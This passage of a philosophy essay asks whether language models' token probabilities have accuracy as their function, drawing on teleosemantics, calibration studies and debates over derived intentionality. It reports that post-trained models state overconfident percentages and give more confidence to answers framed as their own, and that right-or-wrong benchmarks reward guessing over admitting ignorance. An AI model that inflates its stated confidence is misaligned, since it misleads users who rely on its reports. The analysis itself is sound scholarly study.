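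Even then, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that if language models have states with content, that content may not line up with human concepts. A network might track something like "the city that news reports about this country usually come from", which would be Sydney for some kinds of text and Canberra for others. That would be a fact about the world, though not the one the researchers were looking for.

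## Whether later training replaces the function given by log loss

Few people use a base model, because developers usually post-train it before release. If log loss gave the token probabilities the function of matching frequencies in text, that function might survive post-training, be replaced by a new one, or disappear without a replacement. Biologists face a similar question about organs that have taken on new uses or lost their use.

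### Recent selection and vestigial traits

On a modern-history theory only recent selection counts, which is why a penguin's flippers aren't defective wings. Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, sets out the version by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Slightly simplified, an item has the function of doing F if and only if:

1. It belongs to a family whose members are parts of biologically real systems.
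2. Some property passes between members of the family by copying.
3. Members like it exist now partly because earlier members contributed to the fitness of those systems under selection in the recent past.
4. Selection favoured the earlier members because they did F, through having that property.

The first condition as written excludes networks, but the emphasis on recent selection is easy to apply to them. Feathers may have first spread because they kept animals warm, and bones may have begun as stores of phosphate. Recent selection is more likely to have favoured feathers for flight and bones for support, which biologists now consider their functions. If selection no longer favours a trait for doing F, the trait is vestigial with respect to F, though it may have other functions. The philosopher Paul Griffiths, who holds a similar theory, calls a trait that has lost all its functions a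 "vestige simpliciter".

Griffiths also proposes that the period of selection counted as recent should be long enough for a useless trait to start degenerating, as sight does in species that live in caves. For a network, this period could be the number of updates an ability takes to fade once training stops favouring it. A post-training run can then be long enough to matter even if it is much shorter than pre-training.

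Schwartz objects that a useful trait may persist without any recent selection for its usefulness. It may have stopped varying, or selection may maintain it for another reason. For example, researchers bred mice without the gene Syk to learn what it does for immune cells. Most of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because the gene also matters for blood vessels. Selection may therefore maintain Syk because of its role in blood vessels, whatever it does for immunity. On Schwartz's "continuing usefulness" account, a trait has function F if selection favoured it for doing F at some time, perhaps long ago, and doing F has recently made an important contribution to survival and reproduction.

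### What post-training rewards

Some post-training, such as supervised fine-tuning, still uses log loss. Developers train the network on sample answers much as they trained it on web pages, so its probabilities now have to match the frequencies in those answers. If nine in ten sample answers open with "Certainly", 0.9 is the right probability for that word, however rarely it opens a web page. On a modern-history theory, the first function remains, but its target changes.

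Reinforcement learning is different. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and in similar cases the first is right 70% of the time. The network gives the first answer with probability q and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is right. Its average reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

This is the same incentive to exaggerate as under the improper penalty 1 − q(x), so training pushes the probability towards 1. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes the general point that supervised training produces probabilities that match the data, while reinforcement learning produces ones that maximise the expected reward.

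The probability also has a different role in reinforcement learning, where it helps determine what the network writes and only the writing is rewarded, than in pre-training, where it matters only as a forecast. A probability of 0.9 is a worse forecast than 0.7 here, but it makes the network write the right answer more often. Feathers have a similar history if they first served as insulation and were later used for flight.

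Many developers also penalise the model for moving away from its earlier probabilities, as Ziegler and colleagues did in the run with the flipped sign. Suppose the earlier model gave the first answer 0.7, and developers subtract from the reward a multiple of the divergence between the new and old probabilities. The best value of q is then about 0.78 if the multiple is 1, and 0.99 if it is 0.1. The penalty favours the old probabilities because they are old, and would favour inaccurate ones just as strongly, which counts against seeing it as recent selection for the old function.

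### Calibration before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early measurement of the change. OpenAI used part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It sorted the probabilities that the model gave to options A, B, C and D into bins, and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. The pre-trained model was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so the worse calibration wasn't caused by the model forgetting answers. Post-training also greatly improved the model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods.

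Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why pre-training favours calibration even in an imperfect model. They consider all the texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. The model gives these texts a total probability of q, and they make up a proportion p of real text. If we multiply the model's probability for each of them by s, then rescale all probabilities so that they still total one, the slope of the log loss at s = 1 is q − p. If q is 0.8 and p is 0.7, shrinking these probabilities slightly would lower the loss. A model that can learn this simple adjustment shouldn't keep the gap between q and p for long, even if it is wrong about many individual texts.

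In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to the meaning of whole answers. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped the ones that meant the same, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran over 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Many post-trained models were not, and they were usually overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base version and the one with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the third, which developers had trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a proper scoring rule.

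*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on MMLU before and after post-training. It measured calibration error separately for the token probabilities of the four options and for the percentages the models gave when asked how sure they were.

| Model | Token probabilities: before | After | Stated percentages: before | After |
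|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The average error of the token probabilities rose from 0.06 to 0.22, while average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%. The "after" columns use the chat format, in which people normally use these models, but the format explains little of the increase in error. Without it, the post-trained models' average error was still 0.19. *DiCal* (2026) also found that Llama 3.1 8B was well calibrated before post-training and that its post-trained versions were significantly overconfident.

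It is less clear that training *selected* the overconfidence. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did but left models overconfident. To find out why, the researchers drew 64 outputs per question from the base models and checked how often the probability of the final answer exceeded 0.99. They found too little variety in confidence for training to act on, so Schwartz's problem of missing variation arises here too. If nearly all the samples are overconfident, training can't have selected overconfident outputs over cautious ones, though it may still have strengthened the overconfidence by rewarding correct answers.

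### Confidence in words

When a chatbot writes "I'm 70% sure", the 70% is part of its text. A token probability is a number inside the system that helps determine which text it writes, so a model can assign a probability of 0.99 to writing "70%". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that either kind of confidence can be well calibrated while the other is not, and that users see only the text.

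Log loss does not directly link a model's stated confidence to the truth. If someone on a web page writes "I'm 70% sure", pre-training favours predicting those words, whether or not people who write that are right 70% of the time. So it is unsurprising that the base models' stated percentages were much worse calibrated than their token probabilities. The test was also hard, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options, including the three wrong ones. A model that always said 100% would have a calibration error of 0.75, and the post-trained Gemma 3 4B came close to that.

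The same researchers varied who appeared to have given an answer. On average, the post-trained models stated about 18 percentage points more confidence when the conversation presented an answer as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. The researchers had supplied every option, so who appeared to have given an answer was no evidence of whether it was right. If the function of the models' stated confidence is to report the chance that an answer is right, this difference is a clear fault.

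Developers can also train stated confidence directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Damani and colleagues, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the model's stated confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the model does best by stating p, and its average reward is then p². The model therefore still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it wouldn't work here. An answer with an even chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would get 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero.

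Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. With only the right-or-wrong reward, the calibration error of its stated confidence was 0.37 and its accuracy was 63.0%. With the Brier term added, the error was 0.03 and accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.40 for the base model, 0.46 with only the right-or-wrong reward, and 0.21 with the Brier term added.

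If reinforcement learning can give functions, this model's stated confidence recently acquired the function of matching the chance that its answer is right. Its token probabilities did not acquire that function. When the right figure is 70%, the model gets the most reward by writing "70%" every time, so the reward favours giving those tokens a probability close to 1.

The experiment also measured calibration using the average probability of the answer's tokens. In the model trained without the Brier term, the calibration error on this measure was 0.36. Damani and colleagues explain that the model has usually settled on an answer while reasoning. Once it has written "so the city must be Lyon", a probability of 0.99 for "Lyon" is an excellent forecast of the next word. It is overconfident only as an estimate of whether Lyon is correct, which log loss on text does not score.

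### Broken, doing a new job, or left over

To keep text and truth from coming apart, suppose that a base model gave an answer 0.7, that writers give this answer seven times in ten, and that it is right equally often. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability to 0.9. If training can give functions, the theories give these verdicts:

| Theory | Verdict on the 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Designers' intentions | Broken if the lab still wants forecasts, doing a new job if it wants only good answers |
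| Selection at any time | Broken as a forecast, even if it also has a newer job |
| Modern history | Doing a new job if recent training favoured 0.9 for getting right answers written, otherwise left over |
| Continuing usefulness | Broken if accurate probabilities still help the model succeed |
| Dual-aspect theory | Broken by any aspect that still favours accuracy, and possibly doing a new job by another |
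| Etiological norms override design | Broken if models of this type persist because people benefited from accurate probabilities |
| Deployment | Broken for a program that reads the probabilities, but not for one that only needs good answers |

A chatbot still uses its probabilities to choose every word it writes, so they are not entirely vestigial. But their exact sizes might be. In a program that always picks the most probable token, only the ranking affects which token it picks. The exact number is then like the eyes of a naked mole rat, which come from ancestors that could see.

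On the continuing-usefulness account, whether accuracy keeps its function may depend on the token. Rough accuracy could keep it for ordinary words, because it still helps a chatbot that samples its words to write answers that raters like. For the word that decides whether an answer is right, a sharper probability earns more reward, and accuracy may have lost its old function.

Millière and Buckner write that fine-tuning optimises models "for new functions beyond next-token prediction", which fits the new-job verdict. Doing the new job well may even require some loss of calibration. Kalai and colleagues show that, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A lab can avoid many of these errors by training the model to say "I don't know", but the model then no longer matches the text it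 learned from. It would be odd to call the model broken because of that mismatch. Kalai and Vempala had already observed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that post-training reduces both made-up answers and calibration.

Other losses look more like neglect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. If labs use these scores to decide which models to keep, they also select for guessing.

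Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With t at 0.9, the deduction is nine points, so an answer with a 70% chance of being right would lose two points on average. Labs that chose models by these scores would favour models that can estimate how likely they are to be right. That might give some internal estimate of confidence an accuracy function, but that estimate needn't be the token probability.

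The old mechanism may also remain after losing its function, as a penguin's flipper still has the bones of a wing. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can restore calibration after post-training, but that models trained further for performance enter a "non-calibratable regime", where keeping calibration error low takes a different method. Restoring an ability doesn't show that it had kept its function in the meantime. On a modern-history theory, the restoration itself could give the function back.

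### Why calibration scores can't settle it

A forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can likewise bring its calibration error close to zero by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. Kalai and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a model that spreads its probability evenly over every possible text. It passes their threshold test for calibration though it has learned nothing about language. An untrained network could behave like this, and it would have no function on an etiological theory.

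Even impressive calibration can be a side effect, as a heart's regular thumping is, so a good score alone is no reason to think that calibration is a function. Nakkiran and colleagues call calibration about meanings a by-product of next-token prediction. But they explain it by arguing that a model with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy could lower its loss by becoming less confident, so training should correct it. If they are right, the way training corrects the model is a reason to think that calibration about meanings is a function, at least on theories that count learning from error.

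Poor calibration doesn't rule out accuracy as the function either. Things can fail to perform their functions, and calibration can also change with the prompt, which can't change a function that comes from training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on maths problems when they answered at once, but underconfident when they reasoned step by step first. The weights and their history were the same in both conditions. They suggest that a model can learn to adjust its confidence only if it can predict which answers it is likely to reach, and that it can't do this on a hard problem. Similarly, the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B had a calibration error of 0.12 without the chat format and 0.17 with it.

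Two models could also have the same calibration error, and even identical calibration plots, for different reasons. One might be a base model whose developers stopped training it too early, and the other a model that reinforcement learning has pushed towards certainty. Continuing each model's latest stage of training could distinguish them, because the first model's error should shrink while the second's should persist or grow.

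## Whether an aim given by makers can belong to the model

Suppose that log loss gave a base model's probabilities the function of being accurate, and that no later training has replaced that function. People at a lab still chose the loss, gathered the text and started the run. So when the network gives 0.9 to a token that occurs seven times in ten, the mistake could be the network's own, or it could count as a mistake only because somebody relies on the network, as with a faulty petrol gauge. Philosophers debated this question using thermostats and imaginary robots long before language models existed.

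### Gauges and thermostats

Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, gives the most general case for attributing the aim to people. Searle separates the features a thing has whatever anyone thinks of it from those it has only relative to observers, who here include makers, owners and users. A screwdriver has a certain mass and chemical composition independently of observers, but it is a screwdriver only because people made it as one, use it as one or regard it as one. As a rough test, a feature is independent of observers if it could exist in a world that had never contained a sentient being.

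For Searle, functions are always relative to observers, even in biology. Hearts pump blood whatever anyone thinks, but pumping counts as their function only because we value survival. If we thought the most important thing was to glorify God with thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump, and noisier hearts would be better. On this view, accuracy can't be a network's own aim, any more than pumping can be a heart's. Only minds differ, because a person who regards something as a screwdriver has that attitude whatever anyone else thinks.

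Searle has three complaints about theories such as Wright's and Millikan's, which base functions on history. First, he says a heart would still be for pumping blood if Darwin's account of its origin turned out to be false. Second, colds spread germs, and wouldn't exist if they didn't, but nobody thinks colds are *for* spreading germs. Third, a causal history doesn't explain why we call some hearts better than others. Millikan can answer the first complaint in the same way as the objection about William Harvey, since her theory isn't about what people mean by the word "function". The second is less damaging than it looks, since some cold symptoms may well have the function of spreading the virus, even though they don't help the patient. The third is harder to answer if something is a fault only when somebody minds about it. But a functional norm may be only a description, and a history can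 support a description.

Miller, in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, thinks Searle's claim about artifacts is either false or trivial. Designers deliberately give a screwdriver its shape and size, and they intend the process by which it turns a screw. One way to spell out the dilemma is to imagine a screwdriver that everyone has forgotten in a shipwreck. Most people would reject Searle's claim if it means that this object is no longer a screwdriver. If he means only that somebody had to make or use it, few would disagree.

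The philosopher Fred Dretske made a narrower claim, that *instruments* get their functions from us. The needle of a petrol gauge indicates the amount of fuel in the tank, but also the current in the gauge's wires and the weight pulling on the bolts that hold the tank, because it moves with all three. People gave it the job of indicating fuel, which makes it a fuel gauge and makes it wrong when its reading doesn't match the fuel level. Dretske did allow instruments some aboutness of their own. The course notes *Robot Intentionality IV* give the example of a compass, which is about magnetic north in a weak sense because of the causal relation between them. People add a standard by which the instrument can be wrong.

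Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, applies similar reasoning to a thermostat. A simple thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes. The strip's function is to measure temperature because someone put it there for that purpose. Müller concludes that it represents the temperature for us, and would seem to lose this function if we used it for something else. Müller also discusses the Weather Rock, which hangs from a tree in Australia beside a sign explaining that if the rock is wet, it is raining. Perhaps a base model is like a very elaborate Weather Rock, in that its outputs vary with patterns in text and are informative only because we know how to read them.

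### How learning can replace the installer

An installer connects a thermostat's strip to the heating because the strip bends with the temperature. So what the strip indicates explains the connection, but only through what the installer knew and wanted. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argued that learning can give an internal state its role without an installer. Suppose a bird eats a toxic butterfly, gets sick, and then avoids butterflies with that pattern. A brain state that indicates the pattern makes the bird turn away, and the state acquired this role because it indicates the pattern. Nobody assigned the state this role, so if it makes the bird avoid a harmless lookalike, the mistake is the bird's own.

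Log loss recruits features of a network in much the same way. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the score for one of them is b + w·f, where f is the activity of some feature, w is its weight, and b is a constant. Let w start at zero, and let b already give the token a probability q equal to its overall frequency. If y is 1 when the token occurs and 0 when it doesn't, the average push on the weight is

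average of (y − q)·f = average of y·f − (average of y)·(average of f).

The right-hand side is the covariance of the token and the feature, which measures how far they vary together. Suppose the feature has an activity of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the token occurs 70% of the time when the feature is active and 30% when it isn't. The covariance is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10, so training raises the weight. With b adjusting too, the weight settles at about 1.69. The network then gives the token a probability of 0.7 when the feature is active and 0.3 when it isn't, and the average loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.611. If the token were equally common in both cases, the covariance would be zero and the feature would stay unconnected. The feature gets its influence over the output because it indicates which token is coming, much as Dretske's account requires.

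An engineer set this process up. Imagine a householder who buys ten metal strips of unknown composition and a machine that connects the heating to whichever strip follows the temperature best. That strip controls the heating because of what it indicates, and nobody knows which strip it is. Most people would still call the result the householder's thermostat and deny that it has aims of its own. So either very simple devices can have aims of their own, or having them takes more than this kind of recruitment. The strips have nothing like the bird's nausea. The householder decided that following the temperature would count as success, as the lab decided that low log loss would, but the bird's own body made the butterfly a bad meal.

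### The robot and its sleeping owner

In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*, Dennett accepts that machines have derived aims but argues that people do too. The essay starts with the two-bitser, whose responses count as mistakes only because of what people want it to detect.

The essay's next example is a robot. Suppose someone wants to live to see the twenty-fifth century, and can do so only by sleeping in a capsule that needs power and protection for hundreds of years. The sleeper builds a robot to carry the capsule. Since nobody will be awake to give it instructions, the robot has to find energy, avoid danger, deal with other people's robots and change its plans when circumstances change. It may come to pursue projects the sleeper never imagined. If an artifact's aims always derive from its maker's, even the aims of these projects derive from the sleeper's.

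Dennett thinks we are in the same position as the robot. In Richard Dawkins's phrase, people are "survival machines", which natural selection has designed to prolong the futures of their genes. With two steps added to apply it to ownership, the argument runs:

1. If a system's aims come from whatever designed it, those aims are derived.
2. The robot's aims come from its designer, so they are derived.
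3. Natural selection designed people, and their aims come from it in the same way.
4. So people's aims are derived too.
5. People's aims are nevertheless their own.
6. So an aim can be derived and still belong to the system that has it.

If the argument works, the fact that a lab gave a network the aim of accuracy doesn't prevent that aim from being the network's own. But it doesn't show that the aim is the network's own, since the same reasoning would apply to a vending machine.

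The argument will also be hard to accept for anyone who thinks that people's thoughts always have definite contents. Dennett holds that if the evidence supports two readings of a function equally well, there is no further fact about which is right, and that the same goes for what people mean. Suppose people who have met only methane in their marshes call it "glug". A visitor shows them acetylene, a related gas, and they call that "glug" too. If nothing in their past or their habits distinguishes "methane" from a broader meaning that covers both gases, there is no fact about whether they have made a mistake. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether a base model's 0.95 for "Warsaw" is supposed to match what people write or what the capital is.

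### Whether selection has anything to lend

One reply is that nobody can borrow an aim from something that has none. Searle credits Darwin with removing purpose from the account of how species arose. On that view, selection helped to cause people's aims but had no aims to pass on, so the third step fails. The lab did have aims, so a network's aim of accuracy could still be borrowed from the lab, even if our aims are not borrowed from selection.

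Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, accepts that selection has no plan in advance but thinks Dennett can accept this difference, as long as selection explains our aims as a programmer's design explains a computer's. Nanay doubts that it does. One reason is the philosopher Elliott Sober's argument that selection removes some organisms without explaining the traits of the rest. Suppose a mother has a useful new trait, her brother lacks it and dies, and her daughter inherits it. Mutation and inheritance explain why the daughter has the trait, and her uncle's death seems irrelevant. Neander replies that selection helps explain such traits when its effects accumulate over generations. Dretske agreed with Sober, which fits with basing ownership on what an individual learns.

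Nanay's other objection is that a designer gives a function directly to the object designed, as when someone designs a corkscrew to open bottles. Natural selection instead acted on our ancestors' organs, so it can give ours a function only if theirs and ours are of the same type. That brings back the problem of sorting organs into types without relying on their functions. Nanay argues that common ancestry isn't enough to make two organs the same type, because an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg share an ancestry but are different types of limb. Nanay concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense in which ours is not.

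Training is closer to the corkscrew case, because it changes the same network that later makes the predictions. This helps explain how training could give the network a function, but it doesn't settle whose function it is. Nanay also points out that a feature isn't derived just because it depends partly on outside help. A shirt may be white partly because its owner avoided dripping coffee on it that morning, but its whiteness doesn't derive from the owner's success.

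Demski, in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, describes a longer chain of inherited purposes. Gradient descent optimised the language model, people optimised gradient descent, and evolution optimised people. If every aim comes from an earlier process of optimisation, the chain seems to need a starting point. Natural selection is the obvious candidate, but some philosophers in this tradition say that people have original intentionality too, a claim Demski finds baffling. Demski suspects that the search for original aims is "chasing a ghost", and that the real differences between a person's goals and a hammer's purpose lie elsewhere.

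A comment on the post calls intentionality *original* if no other intentionality brought it about, and *intrinsic* if it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. A canal exists because engineers wanted one, but its depth doesn't depend on what anybody thinks. Similarly, a network's aim of accuracy wouldn't be original, because the lab brought it about, but it would be intrinsic if an inaccurate probability were a fault however people interpreted the network.

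### Four tests of ownership

An aim can belong to a system in several senses. The table applies four possible tests to a thermostat, a base model trained with log loss, and a person's beliefs. The entries for the base model assume that training can give it functions.

| Test | Thermostat | Base model | Person's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the aim originate within the system? | No | No | Disputed |
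| Would it persist without the makers' attitudes? | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Does meeting it benefit the system? | No | Probably not | Usually |
| Can the system detect and correct its own errors? | No | Only in a limited way | Often |

The origin of an aim is a poor guide to whose aim it is. A base model fails the test of origin because the lab chose the loss, but that doesn't settle whether the aim is the model's own. Somebody else designed the mind of Choi's bioengineered navigator, but if she wants to find the harbour, the desire is surely hers. Cappelen and Dever (2025) make a similar point about children in *Going Whole Hog*. Parents instil many of their children's interests, but those interests are still the children's own.

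To test persistence, suppose everyone at the lab dies or stops caring about accuracy, and the network runs on in an abandoned data centre. On Searle's view, an inaccurate probability is no longer a fault once nobody has an attitude that would make it one. If the function came from training, it remains, because the network still has the same past. But it also remains if it came from the designers' original intentions, because they did once have those intentions, just as the makers of a thermostat in an empty house once intended it to follow the temperature.

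In a stricter version, nobody intends to make the network in the first place. Suppose a power cut scrambles a settings file, and over a weekend the lab's computers train a network with log loss on whatever text they find. If training is enough to give a network functions, this network's probabilities have the same function as those of a network that engineers trained deliberately. Engineers' intentions would then usually explain why training happens, but they wouldn't make an inaccurate output a fault. An intentionalist can reply that the people who wrote the training program intended it to produce accurate networks, and that this network derives its function from that intention. The example can avoid this reply if the accident also produces the training program, which is much less likely but wouldn't change the arithmetic of training.

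The test of benefit is harder for a network to pass. A heart that pumps helps keep its owner alive. During ordinary pre-training, a network that predicts badly gets larger corrections, and it is hard to see why smaller corrections would be better for it. A lab may copy an accurate model and delete an inaccurate one, but this benefits the accurate model only if existing is good for it.

Cappelen and Dever think that things can go better or worse for ChatGPT because it has goals. One is to answer users' questions helpfully, which they presume it acquired through reinforcement learning. Developers could frustrate that goal by training ChatGPT on misinformation. Cappelen and Dever use the example of children to answer the objection that success matters only to the trainers. They add that ChatGPT can choose goals itself, for instance by deciding whether to try to win or lose a chess game from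 a given position.

Even if they are right, this doesn't give a base model's token probabilities an accuracy aim of their own. Giving helpful answers is a different goal, and reinforcement learning can serve it by making the probabilities less accurate. The view may also be circular, because it counts meeting an aim as good for the model only if the aim is already one of the model's goals. Nor can benefit to the individual be necessary for a function. A honeybee's sting has the function of stinging, even though stinging a mammal usually tears it out and kills the bee.

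A thermostat corrects the temperature of a room but not its own errors. If its strip has bent out of shape, it keeps the room at the wrong temperature and doesn't detect the error. During pre-training, a separate program corrects the network's errors by comparing its predictions with the text and changing the weights. If we count that program as part of the system, the system corrects itself until training ends, but the network alone does not.

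A trained network can still adjust its predictions as it reads. Suppose it starts a long document by giving "tea" a probability of 0.9 in a certain phrase, and the writer uses "tea" only 70 times in the next 100 cases. If the network counts its starting estimate as ten observations, its new probability is (9 + 70)/(10 + 100), or about 0.72. It has used its input to become more accurate, but its weights haven't changed, so it starts the next document at 0.9 again. The adjustment needn't involve detecting an error, since a well-calibrated reader also changes a reasonable first estimate when new evidence comes in.

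The brain also corrects itself. Like Shea, Demski thinks that Swampman's thoughts could soon acquire meaning, because his own brain would start to bring them into line with the world. A chatbot can also reread its answer and withdraw it, but this corrects claims in its text, not its token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models state more confidence in answers presented as their own, which suggests that chatbots are not impartial checkers. But a heart has a function even though it can't detect its own errors. Self-correction matters more for whether a system understands or takes responsibility for its errors than for whether it makes any.

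Of the four tests, the strict version of persistence is therefore the most relevant to an accuracy aim. Hearts and bee stings pass it if a history of selection can give something a function, even though neither is good at correcting itself. A base model also passes if that is true and training is the right kind of history. Its accuracy aim would then be the model's own in the same sense that a sting's function is the bee's, and the model wouldn't need to want accuracy or gain anything from it.

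### Borrowed words and new names

The dispute about ownership differs slightly for the text that models write, because words already have meanings before a model uses them. Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, argues that a language model's sentences can be true or false because its designers intended it to give true answers. Wheeler's thermostat has no intentions, but it displays a truth when it displays "The temperature is 70.3 F". In another example, a father and son both called Samuel share an email account, and their bank sends an automatic message to "Samuel". Nobody at the bank has either of them in mind, but the name refers to only one of them because of the general purposes of the people who run the system.

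Wheeler's argument shows that a standard can be real without being the system's own. The thermostat's display is false if the room is at 60 degrees. But the argument applies to a model only if its designers intended it to give true answers. That is plausible for a chatbot sold as a source of answers, but less so for a base model trained to continue any kind of text, including fiction.

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop a view they call bibliotechnism, according to which language models are like libraries and photocopiers, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the accidental copy still refers to the poet, because it comes from a page where someone used it to refer to him. No designer or user has to intend anything about the copy for the word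 to refer to him.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that even a sentence nobody has written before can inherit its meaning from human writing. A program that picks single words at random from a library could produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by chance, but they judge that the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, as if the wind had written it in sand. If a program instead takes a real sentence and swaps in another name, writing "Plato was born in 1564", the result is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. They argue that language models similarly preserve intelligibility, since models trained on intelligible text usually write intelligible text and models trained on gibberish would write gibberish.

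New names are a harder problem. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But if GPT-4 did invent the name, nobody in the training data had used it for him, so its reference can't come from that data.

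A bibliotechnist could look for the missing link in several groups of people. Post-training raters seem unnecessary, since Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without post-training could do the task well enough. The user who wrote the prompt may also be unnecessary, because a random process could produce the same prompt and the name would still seem to refer. Readers are the most promising group, but they may not be enough. If a frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and came only on nights before rain, listeners could learn about the weather from it, but it wouldn't be a word.

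The remaining group is the model's creators. Wheeler relies on their intentions, and they also supply the first of Hilbert's layers of intent. The creators of a very precise thermometer may intend every reading to refer to the matching temperature, including readings nobody has ever thought about. But suppose one team builds a language model to measure the probabilities of sentences, and another team builds the same model as a chatbot. Lederman and Mahowald find it odd to say that only the chatbot's new names mean anything. This is a good objection to deriving meaning from the creators' purposes. It works less well against deriving an accuracy function from them, because it isn't odd to call an overconfident probability a fault in the first team's measuring device but not in the second team's chatbot.

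Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains how a model's outputs could be meaningful even if the model has no meaningful mental states. Grindrod argues that pre-training doesn't give a model a function that involves the world, because a model could learn to predict text in an artificial language whose words referred to nothing. But people can use public words without having encountered what they refer to. The philosopher Gareth Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who deal with the named thing directly and add information about it, from its consumers, who only pick up the name and the information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and Grindrod thinks language models are consumers of every name they use.

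Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion using Millikan's theory, according to which people keep reproducing a word partly because it does something useful for speakers and hearers. An ant that happens to trace a word in sand isn't reproducing it for that reason. But a language model learned where the word occurs from a long history of people using it for that purpose, so the purpose helps explain why the word appears in the model's text.

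If that is right, the standard for a model's words belongs to the community of speakers, not to the model or its makers. "The capital of Poland is Kraków" is false while Warsaw is the capital, whoever or whatever writes it. That standard also applies when a chatbot writes "I'm 90% sure", because those words have a public meaning. But the network isn't using a word when it assigns a probability of 0.9 to a token, so an accuracy standard for that number has to come from the makers, the users or the training.

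### The charge of merely derived intentionality

Some philosophers accept that a model's outputs mean something but think the model lacks original intentionality, the capacity people have to mean things without borrowing that meaning from someone else. Cappelen and Dever discuss an example Searle gave in 1992. Someone who says "I am thirsty" may really be thirsty, while a lawn that needs water is thirsty only figuratively. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" really means that the speaker is very thirsty, but only because of the people who use French. On this view, a model's outputs are like the French sentence. Emma Borg agrees that language models have no original intentionality and concludes that, although their outputs are meaningful, it may make no sense to say that they understand or think.

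Cappelen and Dever reply that much of our own thinking is derived in the same way. Suppose Alex thinks that quarks come in three colours. She can think this because she learned the words from other people, and her thought is about quarks because those words already referred to quarks. Even her perceptual beliefs get their content from outside her, since evolution selected her perceptual systems to represent certain things. We don't conclude from this that Alex has no beliefs, so we shouldn't deny that a model has beliefs just because its states also get their content from outside.

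The example of quarks is persuasive because Alex does depend on other people's thoughts in that case. The perceptual example has the same weakness as Dennett's argument. Cappelen and Dever call a state's content derived if it originates outside whoever has the state, but Searle's derived meaning comes from someone else's *mind*, and evolution doesn't have one. A critic can therefore say that Alex's words have derived meaning but her visual perceptions don't, and that a text-only model has nothing like those perceptions. Searle also holds that an unconscious mental state can be about something only if it could in principle become conscious. If he is right, a network that can't be conscious has no original intentionality, wherever its aims came from.

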